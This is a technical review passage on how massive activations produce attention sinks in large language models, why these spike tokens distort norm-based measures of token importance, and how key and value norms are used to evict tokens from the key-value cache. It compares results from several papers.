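Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how massive activations arise and how they lead to attention sinks. They call a token with massive activations a spike token. Their account begins with the feed-forward block, which in Llama models computes

$$\text{FFN}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot W_{\text{up}}h\big), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

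where $h$ is the normalised hidden state. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. If it changes little, the block multiplies two linear functions of the same vector, so its output is quadratic in $h$. For the dimensions with massive activations in Llama 2 7B, the output comes close to

$$\text{FFN}(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2$$

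Here $s$ is a unit vector that these dimensions nearly share, and $\lambda_k$ is an unusually large constant for dimension $k$. Before the gain, $h$ has length 64, so its squared dot product with $s$ is 41 when their cosine is 0.1 and 3,318 when it is 0.9. Only tokens whose $h$ points along $s$ therefore get huge values, and the affected dimensions rise together in a fixed ratio. The sizes in the earlier example fit this pattern, since 2,622/1,547 is 1.69 and 802/477 is 1.68.

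The block adds these values to the running total. The following blocks typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller in the same dimensions, so the values persist until a block near the end adds values of similar size and opposite sign.

In between, each attention block receives a normalised copy of the hidden state. The table applies RMSNorm, without its gain, to the magnitudes in the Llama 2 7B example, on the assumption that the four massive activations belong to two tokens.

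| Token | Two largest entries | Typical entry | Norm | Two largest after RMSNorm | Typical entry after RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike token 1 | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 | 3,044 | 55.1 and 32.5 | 0.004 |
| Spike token 2 | 802 and 477 | 0.2 | 933 | 55.0 and 32.7 | 0.014 |
| Ordinary token | – | 0.2 | 19 | – | 0.67 |

One spike token has three times the norm of the other, but attention receives almost the same vector from both, with almost nothing specific to the word left in it. A spike token's key is therefore almost constant across texts, and in many heads the queries align better with it than with the keys of ordinary tokens. Those heads put most of their attention on the spike token, which makes it an attention sink. Its value vector tends to have a small norm, so this attention adds little to the output.

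The first token becomes a spike token because it can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear transformation to it in every text, which turns its vector towards $s$. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in early layers, and this has a similar effect. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each token in the vocabulary of Llama 2 7B in first position, and 31,887 of the 32,000 became spike tokens. In six other Llama and Qwen models, the share was at least 98 per cent. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed from their initial values, like the under-trained tokens that Land and Bartolo studied.

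### Disagreements about the cause

In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) dispute the assumption that SiLU changes the vector little. Of six models, only Llama 2 7B came close to preserving the vector's direction and length through SiLU, with a cosine of 0.97 and a ratio of lengths of 0.81. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the figures were 0.23 and 0.16.

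They propose instead that a single entry in the block's input acts as a switch for massive activations. In Llama 3.2 1B, the first token had a value of 8.8 in dimension 894, while its other entries were all below 2. Massive activations appeared when they fed the block random vectors with the largest value moved to dimension 894, but not when they moved it to dimension 0 or 1742. They found such a switch in all six models, each in a different dimension.

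Despite this dispute, in both explanations the output grows with the square of the input's component along one direction. For Mao and colleagues, that direction is a single dimension. Their derivation needs only a large value in that dimension, so it also works where SiLU changes the vector a lot.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the normalisation step a larger role. In layer 7 of Qwen3 4B, the learned gain of the normalisation step before the feed-forward block amplifies the first token much more than the others, and the block then amplifies it again. The massive activations were smaller but still present without this normalisation step, and they faded in later layers without the feed-forward block. Shi and colleagues located such a layer in ten models, including layer 6 in Llama 3.1 8B, whereas Oh and colleagues found it at layer 2 in the closely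 related Llama 3 8B.

These papers explain how a trained model produces the values, but not why training favours them. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the reason in the gradients, the signals that tell each part of the network how to change. During training, the gradient at token $s$'s value vector is

$$\nabla_{v_s} = \sum_{t\ge s}\alpha_{ts}\, g_t$$

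where $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output for position $t$. If 1,000 later tokens each give the first token half their attention, its weights sum to 500, so it can receive an enormous gradient. RMSNorm reduces the gradient on the way back to the hidden state, roughly in proportion to the hidden state's length. A vector ten times as long therefore passes on about a tenth as much, and on this account the model learns long vectors at sinks to keep training stable.

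To test this, Chen and colleagues trained models with 0.3 billion and 1 billion parameters in which short value vectors passed back less gradient. The sinks remained, but the first token's norm fell sharply. Changing only the gradients, without altering the forward computation, gave a similar result in the smaller model. The researchers also found unusually large gradients at the first token in four pretrained models, but they didn't retrain those.

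Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, suggest another purpose. Under RMSNorm, one huge entry shrinks all the others, which gives the model a way to control their scale. When they limited activations to 100 while training a 2-billion-parameter model, training broke down. Their explanation also covers what they call residual sinks, which are dimensions that are large at nearly every token.

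Researchers also disagree about whether spikes cause sinks or the reverse. Shi and colleagues treat sinks as a consequence of massive activations, and one experiment by Mao and colleagues seems to support this view. Overwriting the switch at the first token of Llama 3.2 1B removed the massive activations and cut that token's average share of attention from 0.89 to 0.46. The 0.46 overstates the remaining sink, because the first token can attend only to itself. Even uniform attention would give it an average share of 0.29 in a ten-token sentence.

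However, a model can learn sinks without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained several 7-billion-parameter models and measured the sink ratio, the share of heads that give some early token more than 30 per cent of their attention on average.

| Training set-up | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
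| Element-by-element function instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Trained to predict only tokens 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

A trained model may therefore need its massive activations to form sinks, while a model trained differently forms them by other means. In the last row, massive activations grew tenfold as sinks became rarer, which fits poorly with Chen and colleagues' account. But the sink ratio covers only the first 64 tokens, where this model was not trained to predict, so there may be later sinks that the ratio doesn't count.

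The explanations rest on quite different sets of models:

| Paper | Proposed cause | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Sun, Canziani and colleagues | Shared direction that an early feed-forward block amplifies | Detailed analysis of Llama 2 7B; similar pattern in seven Llama and Qwen models |
| Mao and colleagues | One large entry in that block's input | Six models from four families |
| Shi and colleagues | Normalisation gain and feed-forward block together | Detailed analysis of Qwen3 4B; layer located in ten models |
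| Chen and colleagues | Large gradients at sinks during training | Trained models of 0.3 and 1 billion parameters; gradients measured in four others |
| Qiu and colleagues | Need to rescale other entries | Mainly trained models of 2 billion parameters; activations inspected in four open models |

### A necessary token and an irrelevant word

All these accounts agree that the hidden state with the largest norm may belong to a word that contributes almost nothing to the text's meaning, and this is the fact that matters most for using norms to measure importance. In *The zither music was not good*, the largest norm in the middle layers of Llama 2 7B would almost certainly belong to *The*, assuming the text has no start-of-text token. Deleting *The* would do little harm, because *zither* (or its first piece) would then come first and get the massive activations instead. But setting those activations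 to zero inside the model would ruin its predictions.

The first test removes a word, and the second removes a constant that the model stores at that word's position. A norm of 3,044 reflects this constant, which hardly changes from text to text, so the norm can't show whether the first word matters more in one review than in another.

The size of the norm also depends on training choices unrelated to language, such as weight decay. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that turning off weight decay tripled the largest activation and made predictions slightly worse. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) found that the activation's peak during training varies roughly as $\lambda^{-1/2}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay, so quartering the decay would roughly double the peak.

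### How one or two tokens distort the statistics

In this hypothetical example, norms track contribution almost perfectly for ordinary words. The norms for the first token and the full stop come from Llama 2 7B, but the other norms and all the contributions are invented.

| Token | Norm | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| The | 3,044 | 0.01 |
| zither | 18 | 0.05 |
| music | 19 | 0.10 |
| was | 17 | 0.02 |
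| not | 22 | 0.50 |
| good | 21 | 0.30 |
| . | 933 | 0.00 |

The average norm is 582, although five of the seven tokens have norms of about 20. The Pearson correlation between norm and contribution is 0.96 for the five words in the middle but −0.40 for all seven tokens. A researcher who used all seven tokens would conclude that norms are misleading, even though they closely track contribution for most of the words.

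The problem is smaller in longer texts, but it remains. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, including the same two spike tokens, which contribute nothing. The norms of the other 98 rise evenly from 15 to 25 as their contributions rise from 0 to 1. The two spikes raise the average norm from 20 to 59 and change the correlation between norm and contribution from 1 to −0.20. Standardising the norms, as Wu and colleagues did to choose words for replacement, would not solve the problem either. The standard deviation is about 313, so the most and least important of the other 98 tokens would differ by only 0.03 standard deviations.

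The next table shows the results of applying several remedies to both texts. The third row uses hypothetical norms of 160 for the first token and 50 for the full stop, each calculated without the token's two largest entries.

| Method | Correlation, 7 tokens | Correlation, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens, raw norms | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| Leave out the first token | −0.40 | −0.14 |
| Leave out the two largest dimensions | −0.35 | 0.00 |
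| Use ranks instead of norms | −0.25 | 0.88 |
| Leave out both spike tokens | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Leaving out spike tokens works best, but it requires finding them. The common shortcut of dropping only the first position keeps the full stop here, and in some models it keeps the main spike too. Oh and colleagues found that Mistral 7B had massive activations at the first full stop and none at the first word. When they added a start-of-text token, the massive activations moved to it from the full stop. McClendon and colleagues report that the position can differ even between models that vary only in their random starting values, so they locate it by looking for the largest activations. Adding a start-of-text token is still worthwhile because the excluded position is then less likely to hold a real word.

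Removing dimensions keeps every word in the analysis, but the largest dimensions also vary between models. Three versions of Pythia 410M, trained from different random starting values, had no overlap in their three largest dimensions. Removing one or two dimensions may also not be enough. In the Llama 2 7B example, the fifth-largest activation alone was 157, about eight times the norm of an ordinary token. In a 51-million-parameter model that McClendon and colleagues trained, zeroing the largest dimension changed the spike token's norm by only about 5 per cent, because many other dimensions were nearly as large.

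A norm corrected to use only a spike token's remaining entries would also measure something that has little influence on later blocks, because after normalisation these entries are about 160 times smaller in the example's first token than in an ordinary token.

The dimensions should also be left out only when calculating the norm, never removed from the model. When Shi and colleagues masked the largest entries of the spike token in a fine-tuned Qwen3 4B, accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test, fell from 80 to 49 per cent. Masking random entries reduced it to 56 per cent. Masking the dimensions with the largest normalisation gains left it at 81 per cent, so not every part of the vector is essential.

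Ranks require no knowledge of the model and work well in long texts, where two misplaced tokens have little effect, but in a short sentence those tokens can reverse the result. Ranks also leave the spike token at the top of the list, which affects any method that keeps or removes the highest-ranked tokens.

### Models with fewer massive activations

Another option is to use a model that has no massive activations to begin with. *Gated attention* multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, computed from the current hidden state:

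$$y_i' = \sigma(x_i W^G)\odot y_i$$

Such a gate can shut off a head's output when it wouldn't be useful, so the head doesn't have to send its attention to a sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) compared several versions. Without gating, massive activations first appeared at the feed-forward block of layer 6, and strong sinks appeared from the same layer. Gating only the value vectors reduced the massive activations but left some of the sink, which is further evidence that sinks don't require massive activations.

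According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the best version in a 15-billion-parameter model cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to 94. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found a similar effect in their 7-billion-parameter model, where a separate gate for each head reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 186 without changing perplexity. Gates that were the same for every input reduced it only to about 1,900, so the larger reduction requires a gate that responds to the text.

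*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) connects this result to the gradient explanation. The gate scales down the gradient from each later token to the first token's value vector, which reduces the pressure to develop a hidden state with a large norm. In the paper's experiments, massive activations were weaker with gating in Pythia 410M and a 1-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Gating doesn't always remove very large values, however. In Qiu and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter model, it lowered the largest activation only from 6,000 to 2,800. Adding a second gate after each normalisation step reduced it to 430 and slightly improved the model's predictions.

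OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models give each attention head a learned sink that belongs to no token. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) reports that the 20-billion-parameter version sends 34 to 48 per cent of its attention to these sinks. Qiu and colleagues found no massive activations at real tokens in GPT-OSS. In models with 124 million parameters, *Abstention and Noise Filtering* found that a learned sink reduced attention to the first token to 0.5 per cent, whereas two designs with only a gate kept a first-token sink.

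These experiments measure activation sizes, attention and prediction quality, but they don't compare norms with token importance, so they don't show whether norms are a better guide to importance in gated models. The distortion from the first token should at least be much smaller. The largest activation Qiu and colleagues found in Qwen3-Next, a gated model, was only 38.5.

Residual sinks remain in both Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS. They affect norms differently, by making them more similar across tokens. Suppose one dimension has a value of 30 at every token, and the remaining dimensions have a norm of 17 for one word and 22 for another. The full norms are then 34.5 and 37.2, so a difference of 29 per cent shrinks to 8 per cent. The order stays the same if the value is exactly constant, but raising it from 30 to 34 at the first word would increase that word's norm to 38.0 and reverse the order.

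## Key and value norms for shrinking the key-value cache

Attention sinks also affect the main practical use of norms, which is saving memory while a model generates text. Many methods shrink the key-value cache by evicting tokens, or deleting their keys and values. These methods have to choose which tokens to evict without access to the model's later output or the user's later questions, and the model can't attend to an evicted token again. A token is important in this setting if later tokens would give it a lot of attention, or if deleting it would change the answer.

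Most methods for shrinking the cache predict future attention from past attention. H2O adds up all the attention a token has received, while Scissorhands counts only the attention from recent tokens. Attention weights are awkward to obtain, though, because FlashAttention, a widely used program for computing attention quickly, never stores all of them. Computing a norm requires only the cached vector, so a method can score a token as soon as it enters the cache.

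### Keeping the shortest keys

Devoto, Zhao and colleagues (2024) noticed in *A Simple and Effective L2 Norm-Based Strategy for KV Cache Compression* that the tokens with the most attention in Llama 2 7B, such as the start-of-text token and full stops, had keys with much smaller norms than other tokens. They therefore evict the tokens with the largest key norms, treating a large norm as a sign that a token is less important.

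To check how general the pattern is, they compared evicting the longest keys first with an ideal method that uses the attention weights to evict the least-attended tokens first. Suppose four tokens receive 60, 25, 10 and 5 per cent of the attention and have key norms of 5, 9, 8 and 12. Evicting the longest keys first loses 5 per cent of the attention after one token, 30 after two and 40 after three. The ideal method loses 5, 15 and 40 per cent. The two differ only at the second step, by 15 points, so the total gap for this head is 0.15. A gap of zero would mean that key norms rank the tokens perfectly.

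On 1,024 Wikipedia passages, the gap was small in most layers of Llama 2 7B but larger in the first two layers and in some layers around the twelfth. Versions of the model adapted to longer texts showed much the same pattern.

Devoto and colleagues then evicted tokens and measured the effect on several tasks. In the needle-in-a-haystack and passkey tests, the model has to find a fact or a number hidden in a long text. They also used five tasks from LongBench, a collection of tasks on long documents.

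| Task | Model | Cache evicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting Wikipedia text | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma | 50% | Perplexity unchanged |
| Needle in a haystack | Llama 2 7B, adapted to 80,000 tokens | 30% | No loss |
| | | 50% | 99% accuracy |
| Passkey | Llama 2 7B, adapted to 80,000 tokens | 90% | 100% accuracy |
| LongBench | Llama 3.1 8B and the adapted Llama 2 7B | 50% | Small fall in accuracy |

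Evicting random tokens did more damage, and evicting the shortest keys reduced accuracy to almost zero on the needle test and to zero on the passkey test. These comparisons are less informative than they look, because the start-of-text token, which is an attention sink, has one of the shortest keys. Evicting the shortest keys always removes it, and random eviction often does. Losing a sink can be enough to ruin a model's output, so a fairer test would protect the first few tokens in every condition.

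Devoto and colleagues also made a more useful comparison, with a version they built of FastGen, another eviction method. Their version keeps only recent tokens, punctuation and special tokens. With up to half of the cache evicted, Llama 3 8B predicted Wikipedia text better when tokens were evicted by key norm than by this rule, so key norms seem to capture more than which tokens are punctuation.

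The method skips the first two layers by default because the relation is weak there. Skipping only the first layer gave markedly lower retrieval accuracy on the needle test than skipping two, while skipping a third layer made little further difference.

### Why a longer key can receive less attention

A key's score before the softmax is its norm times the scaled query norm, $\|q\|/\sqrt{d_k}$, times the cosine of the angle between the query and the key. Suppose the scaled query norm is 1 and the cosine is −0.3 for both of two keys. A key of norm 5 then scores −1.5 and a key of norm 15 scores −4.5. After the softmax, the shorter key gets $e^3$, or about 20, times as much attention as the longer one. If the cosine were +0.3, the longer key would get about 20 times as much.

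This works only if the angles are similar. A key of norm 15 with a cosine of −0.05 scores −0.75, which is higher than the shorter key's −1.5.

Sinks seem to get their attention differently, from the direction of their keys. Devoto and colleagues found that the keys of low-norm tokens have a few large entries and are close to zero elsewhere. They suggest that many queries align with the direction of these entries, whatever the queries' content. Setting the large entries to zero changed the attention pattern considerably, but zeroing a random entry did not. A sink with a key of norm 5 and a cosine of +0.6 would score 3, giving it about 1,800 times the attention of an ordinary token that scores −4.5. The key's low norm doesn't explain this, since a longer key in the same direction would score even higher.

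The overall relation may therefore reflect both short sink keys that align well with the queries and ordinary keys that point away from them. Devoto and colleagues acknowledge that they have no full theoretical explanation.

The same attention weights can favor either short or long keys, because adding the same vector to every cached key changes all of a query's scores by the same amount, which the softmax cancels. Suppose keys are single numbers, the query is −0.3 and the keys are 5 and 15, which again gives scores of −1.5 and −4.5. Subtracting 20 from both keys turns them into −15 and −5, with scores of 4.5 and 1.5. The attention weights are the same as before, but now the longer key gets 20 times as much attention as the shorter one. As with VOID in word2vec, a length measured from zero is informative only if zero is a good reference point.

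### Similar attention, different answers

Liu, O'Halloran and colleagues (2024), in *HASHEVICT*, confirmed the relation in Llama 3 8B. They plotted key norms against attention for several heads in one layer, leaving out the first token, and still found that low key norms were associated with high attention. They also measured the gap from ideal eviction in all 1,024 heads and found that it was very small when eviction was based on key norms.

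They then compared eviction by key norm with their own method, HashEvict, which uses only the directions of the keys and the query. It multiplies each key by a random matrix and records the sign of each entry in the result, which gives a short string of bits. It does the same for the current query and evicts the key whose bits differ most from the query's. Keys that point away from the query tend to differ in many bits, whatever their norms.

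The table shows results for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with half of the cache kept. The middle column is the share of attention that would have gone to evicted tokens. The last column is GPT-4o's average rating, from 1 to 5, of how similar the answers were to the correct ones. With the full cache, the average was 3.85.

| Method | Attention lost | Similarity to correct answer |
|---|---|---|
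| H2O | 1.4% | 3.80 |
| HashEvict | 3.4% | 3.46 |
| Key norm | 3.4% | 2.19 |
| Scissorhands | 4.5% | 3.58 |

Key norms and HashEvict lost almost the same amount of attention, but key norms produced far worse answers. Scissorhands lost the most attention and still produced good answers. The tokens that receive high attention are evidently not always the ones the answer depends on.

Liu, O'Halloran and colleagues argue that selecting tokens by key norm keeps only those with the highest attention, whereas reasoning also needs tokens with moderate attention. Timing may also matter, because a number in a maths problem may receive little attention until the one step that uses it. A key's norm never changes, so the method ranks a token the same way at every step, while HashEvict compares keys with the latest query.

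The test may understate how well key norms work, because Liu, O'Halloran and colleagues don't mention skipping the first two layers. The difference was also much smaller on other tasks. On medical exam questions with half the cache kept, the ratings were 2.85 for key norms and 3.02 for HashEvict. On two retrieval tasks the methods were about equal, but both did much worse on a needle test once the cache shrank to half. That test hides several similar facts in the text, so it is probably harder than the one on which Llama 2 7B had reached 99 per cent.

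Choosing tokens by key norm is fast, however. In a news summarisation test with 30 per cent of the cache kept, the model read its input at about 20,600 tokens per second with key norms and 13,000 with H2O.

### Image tokens

The same relation appears when a language model processes images. *ViTCoP* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a strong negative correlation between an image token's key norm and the attention the token receives in LLaVA-1.5-7B. This model turns an image into 576 tokens and passes them to a language model along with the user's question. Keeping only the 20 per cent of these tokens that receive the most attention preserves about 95 per cent of the model's performance.

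Their method first removes redundant tokens in the image encoder. In the second layer of the language model, it groups the remaining tokens by similarity, keeps those with the smallest key norms in each group and merges the rest. It prunes by key norm again in layer 22. With 64 of the 576 tokens retained, the model kept an average of 94.7 per cent of its performance across 11 benchmarks.

They also ran one version that used only key norms inside the language model and another that used only attention. These scored 62.63 and 62.54 on MMBench, a multiple-choice test about images, compared with 63.06 for the full method. The similar scores suggest that key norms can replace attention here, but the comparison didn't include a version that chose tokens at random. If the first stage has already removed the useless tokens, almost any choice among the rest might score about 62.5. LLaVA-1.5-7B is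 also not a fully independent test, since its language model is a fine-tuned Llama 2.

### TriAttention: when longer keys score higher

The sign of the relation can also depend on how far apart two tokens are. Most current language models encode position with RoPE (rotary position embedding), which splits every query and key into pairs of entries and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. Rotation doesn't change a key's norm, but it does change the key's angle to the query. For a query and a key $\Delta$ positions apart, the dot product is

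$$q\cdot k = \sum_f \|q_f\|\,\|k_f\|\cos(\omega_f\Delta + \phi_f)$$

where $f$ runs over the pairs, $\omega_f$ is the speed at which pair $f$ rotates and $\phi_f$ is the angle between the query's pair and the key's pair before rotation. Consider a pair that rotates by 0.01 radians per position, with $\phi_f = 0$. The cosine is close to 1 for neighbouring tokens and −1 for tokens 314 positions apart. A larger norm in this pair therefore raises the attention from nearby queries and lowers it from queries 314 positions away.

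*TriAttention* (2026) uses this formula to predict attention from future queries. It relies on the finding that, before rotation, a head's queries cluster around a fixed average. In Qwen3-8B, the length of the average query was more than 95 per cent of the average query length in 85 per cent of heads, which is only possible if the queries all point in similar directions. The method therefore uses the average query in place of the unknown future ones, and adds a second term based on norms:

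$$S = \underbrace{\sum_f \|\bar q_f\|\,\|k_f\|\cos(\omega_f\Delta+\phi_f)}_{\text{distance term}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_f \big(\overline{\|q_f\|}-\|\bar q_f\|\big)\,\|k_f\|}_{\text{norm term}}$$

Here $\bar q_f$ is the average query and $\overline{\|q_f\|}$ the average query length, both for pair $f$. The method averages the score over future distances from 1 to 65,536 tokens and evicts the keys with the lowest scores. A longer key can raise or lower the score through the distance term, but it always raises the score through the norm term, because the average query can't be longer than the average query length.

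The norm term accounts for queries that differ from the average, and a simple calculation shows why longer keys should benefit. Suppose the score of a key with norm $n$ varies from query to query along a bell curve, with a mean of $-0.3n$ and a standard deviation of $0.2n$. The average of its exponential, which is its average weight before the softmax divides by the total, is

$$e^{-0.3n \,+\, (0.2n)^2/2}$$

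For norms of 5 and 15 this gives $e^{-1}$ and $e^{0}$, so the longer key has 2.7 times the average weight of the shorter one. Its average is higher because a few queries align with it and give it a very large weight. For a typical query, its weight is only a twentieth of the shorter key's, as in the earlier example. If queries vary less, with a standard deviation of $0.1n$, the shorter key also has the larger average weight, by a factor of about 7. Short keys are therefore safer to keep when queries are predictable, but long keys may matter when an unusual query depends on one particular token.

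The paper tested the method on the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition that sets 30 problems a year. Qwen3-8B could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer but keep only 2,048 in the cache. SnapKV ranks tokens by the attention they receive from recent queries.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 57.1% | 40.8% |
| TriAttention | 42.1% | 32.9% |
| TriAttention, norm term only | 18.8% | 21.2% |
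| SnapKV | 34.6% | 20.0% |

The norm term performs poorly by itself. In a separate comparison, removing it lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 45.8 to 40.4 per cent, so it seems to add something to the distance term. But with eight attempts per problem, the difference is only 13 answers out of 240, and the full method's score differed by 3.7 points between the two comparisons. The norm term also gives most weight to the pairs where queries vary most, so these results don't show how well simply keeping the longest keys would work.

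### A model that normalises its keys

*TriAttention* also includes a baseline called KnormPress, which keeps the keys with the smallest norms. The table shows average scores on 16 LongBench tasks for Qwen3-8B with half of the cache kept. StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones, whatever they contain.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full cache | 47.2 |
| TriAttention | 48.1 |
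| SnapKV | 45.2 |
| StreamingLLM | 39.4 |
| Shortest keys | 35.1 |

Keeping the keys with the smallest norms did worse overall than StreamingLLM, which ignores content when choosing which tokens to keep. The norm-based method scored higher on a few tasks, including finding the right passage in a long text (79.1 against 55.2), but much lower on code completion (31.7 against 64.7 on one of the two code tasks).

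On the five LongBench datasets that Devoto and colleagues used, Qwen3-8B's average score falls from 41.8 with the full cache to 23.8 when only the shortest keys are kept. They found only a small fall for Llama 3.1 8B at the same level of compression.

One likely reason is that Qwen3 models, unlike Llama models, apply RMSNorm to each head's queries and keys before the rotation. Key norms then differ only because of the learned gain, as was largely true of BERT's hidden states. A Qwen3 key therefore has a low norm if most of its magnitude is in dimensions with a low gain, and there is no obvious reason why such keys should receive more attention.

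The comparison doesn't prove this, because the two model families also differ in their training and the two tests may have compressed different layers. A clean test would be to train the same model with and without key normalisation. Until someone does this, the results for Llama are weak grounds for using key norms in a model that normalises its keys.

### Multiplying attention by the value norm

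Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator*, ranked cached tokens by weight times norm, much as Kobayashi and colleagues had scored tokens in BERT. They multiply the attention score from H2O or Scissorhands by the L1 norm of the token's value vector:

$$I_k = S_k\,\|v_k\|_1$$

In Llama 2 7B Chat, value norms differed widely between tokens in every layer and head. The two attention sinks at the start of the text had value norms close to zero in most heads from layer 3 to layer 31. In some heads of the last layer, the second sink received less attention than other tokens and had a much larger value norm.

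Guo and colleagues tested the method on 16 LongBench tasks, keeping half of the cache, with Llama 2 7B Chat and Vicuna 7B, a fine-tuned Llama 2 that accepts longer texts. Adding the value norm improved the result on 12 to 14 of the tasks, depending on the model and the attention score used. The table gives the average of the published scores over all the tasks, which is only a rough summary because the tasks use different measures.

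| Model | Attention score | Attention alone | Times value norm | Full cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | H2O | 31.8 | 32.2 | 32.7 |
| | Scissorhands | 31.7 | 32.4 | 32.7 |
| Vicuna 7B | H2O | 30.5 | 31.5 | 31.8 |
| | Scissorhands | 29.7 | 31.3 | 31.8 |

The gains are small in absolute terms, but they recover roughly half to four fifths of the performance lost to eviction. The choice of norm made little difference. On four question-answering tasks, the L1 norm averaged 28.0 and the L2 norm 27.7.

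However, the formula would often evict sinks because their value norms are tiny, so Guo and colleagues always keep the first 20 tokens in Llama 2 and the first 40 in Vicuna. The H2O and Scissorhands baselines had no such rule. Some of the improvement may therefore come from protecting the start of the prompt, which often contains the instructions, rather than from the value norm. Giving the baselines the same protection would separate the two effects.

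### What eviction does to a head's output

The need for an exception shows that weight times norm is the wrong measure of what eviction does. When a method evicts a token, the softmax shares its attention among the remaining tokens. If $y$ is the head's output before the output matrix, and token $j$ has attention weight $\alpha_j$ and value $v_j$, the output without that token is $(y - \alpha_j v_j)/(1-\alpha_j)$. The change is therefore

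$$y' - y = \frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\,(y - v_j)$$

The size of this change depends on the distance between the value and the output, not on the value's norm. For a sink with an attention weight of 0.6 and a value near zero, the change is about $1.5y$, so the output becomes about 2.5 times as long. But multiplying the attention weight by the value's norm gives the same token a score of almost zero.

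The formula can also misjudge ordinary tokens. Suppose the output is (3, 0), and two tokens each have a weight of 0.2:

| Token | Value | Weight × L2 norm | Change if evicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 0.60 | 0 |
| B | (0, 0.5) | 0.10 | 0.76 |

Evicting token A changes nothing because its value equals the output. Evicting token B changes the output by about a quarter of the output's length, even though B's value is much shorter than A's. The value norm is a good approximation only when the output is short compared with the individual values, as can happen when the values point in many directions and partly cancel.

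The equation covers one query in one head. A method that evicts tokens in advance would still have to predict the weight and the output for later queries, which is harder than computing a norm.

### Mixed results for value norms

Later work found that the value norm doesn't always help. In *KVCompose*, Akulov, Sana and colleagues (2025) rank tokens by attention, let each head keep a different set of tokens and give some layers more cache space than others. They found that value norms can differ between tokens by a factor of up to about 100, so weighting by them could change the ranking a great deal.

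Akulov and colleagues tried two versions of the weighting, one using the norm of the value itself and the other using the norm of the value after multiplication by the output matrix, the vector Kobayashi and colleagues measured. The tests used a tenth of RULER, a benchmark of retrieval, counting and question-answering tasks on texts of up to 4,096 tokens. Weighting modestly improved results for Qwen models in some configurations but clearly worsened them for Llama 3.1 8B, so Akulov and colleagues used only attention.

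Sinks may explain the poor result for Llama, because the paper describes no rule that protects the first tokens. With a hundredfold range of norms, a sink with a weight of 0.9 and a value norm of 1 scores 0.9, while a word with a weight of 0.05 and a norm of 50 scores 2.5, so the method would evict the sink first. Nobody has tested this explanation, but a simple test would be to add the exception used by Guo and colleagues.

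Expected Attention (Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou, 2025) also weights tokens by their value norms, but it uses estimated attention from future queries instead of past attention. Akulov and colleagues included it as a baseline and combined accuracy at all compression levels into a single score. Averaged over three models and two ways of running the test, it scored 56.3, the lowest of the seven methods. StreamingLLM scored 58.6 and KVCompose 82.3.

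The scores behind those averages differ widely between models. When the methods compressed the text without access to the question, Expected Attention scored 68.6 on Llama 3.1 8B, ahead of SnapKV's 61.4, but only 42.1 on Qwen2.5 7B. When each head could keep a different number of tokens, Expected Attention's average rose to 79.2, against 60.4 for SnapKV. None of these comparisons isolates the value norm. But Expected Attention did best on the Llama model for which value norms had harmed KVCompose, so whether they do harm probably depends on the rest of the method as well as the model.

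*DepthKV* (Dehghanighobadi and Fischer, 2026) uses H2O's attention score both with and without the value norm, and suggests another reason why results vary. Dehghanighobadi and Fischer used the attention-only version to prune the cache one layer at a time in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Most of the damage came from pruning a few layers, which differed between models and between datasets. A norm that ranks tokens badly in one of those layers could therefore do more harm than its average accuracy suggests, and a fixed list of layers to skip, such as the first two, may not suit every model.

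### Which way each norm points

The evidence supports evicting the longest keys in Llama 2 and Llama 3, mainly for retrieval and for predicting ordinary text, but not for multi-step reasoning or in Qwen3-8B. The attention formula doesn't determine whether longer keys receive more or less attention, so anyone applying the rule to a new model should first run sample texts through it and measure the gap from ideal eviction in each head. The same test can show whether keeping the longest keys works better in some heads. A small gap would only show that the method keeps the tokens with high attention, so a test on the actual task is still necessary.

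A longer value vector adds more to the output if the attention weights are equal. The value norm is therefore useful only as a correction to an attention score, and the first tokens need separate protection. Guo and colleagues suggest combining key and value norms so that a method would not need attention weights. In a Llama model, such a method would favour tokens with short keys and long values, but they did not test it.

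## Norms compared with attention, gradients and removal

Most of the cache experiments compared one norm with one attention score. Mudarisov and colleagues compared more measures in open language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They ranked tokens by hidden-state norm, attention, gradient × activation and a new measure, the Fisher score, then pruned the lowest-ranked tokens and recorded how much the predictions worsened.

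### The Fisher score

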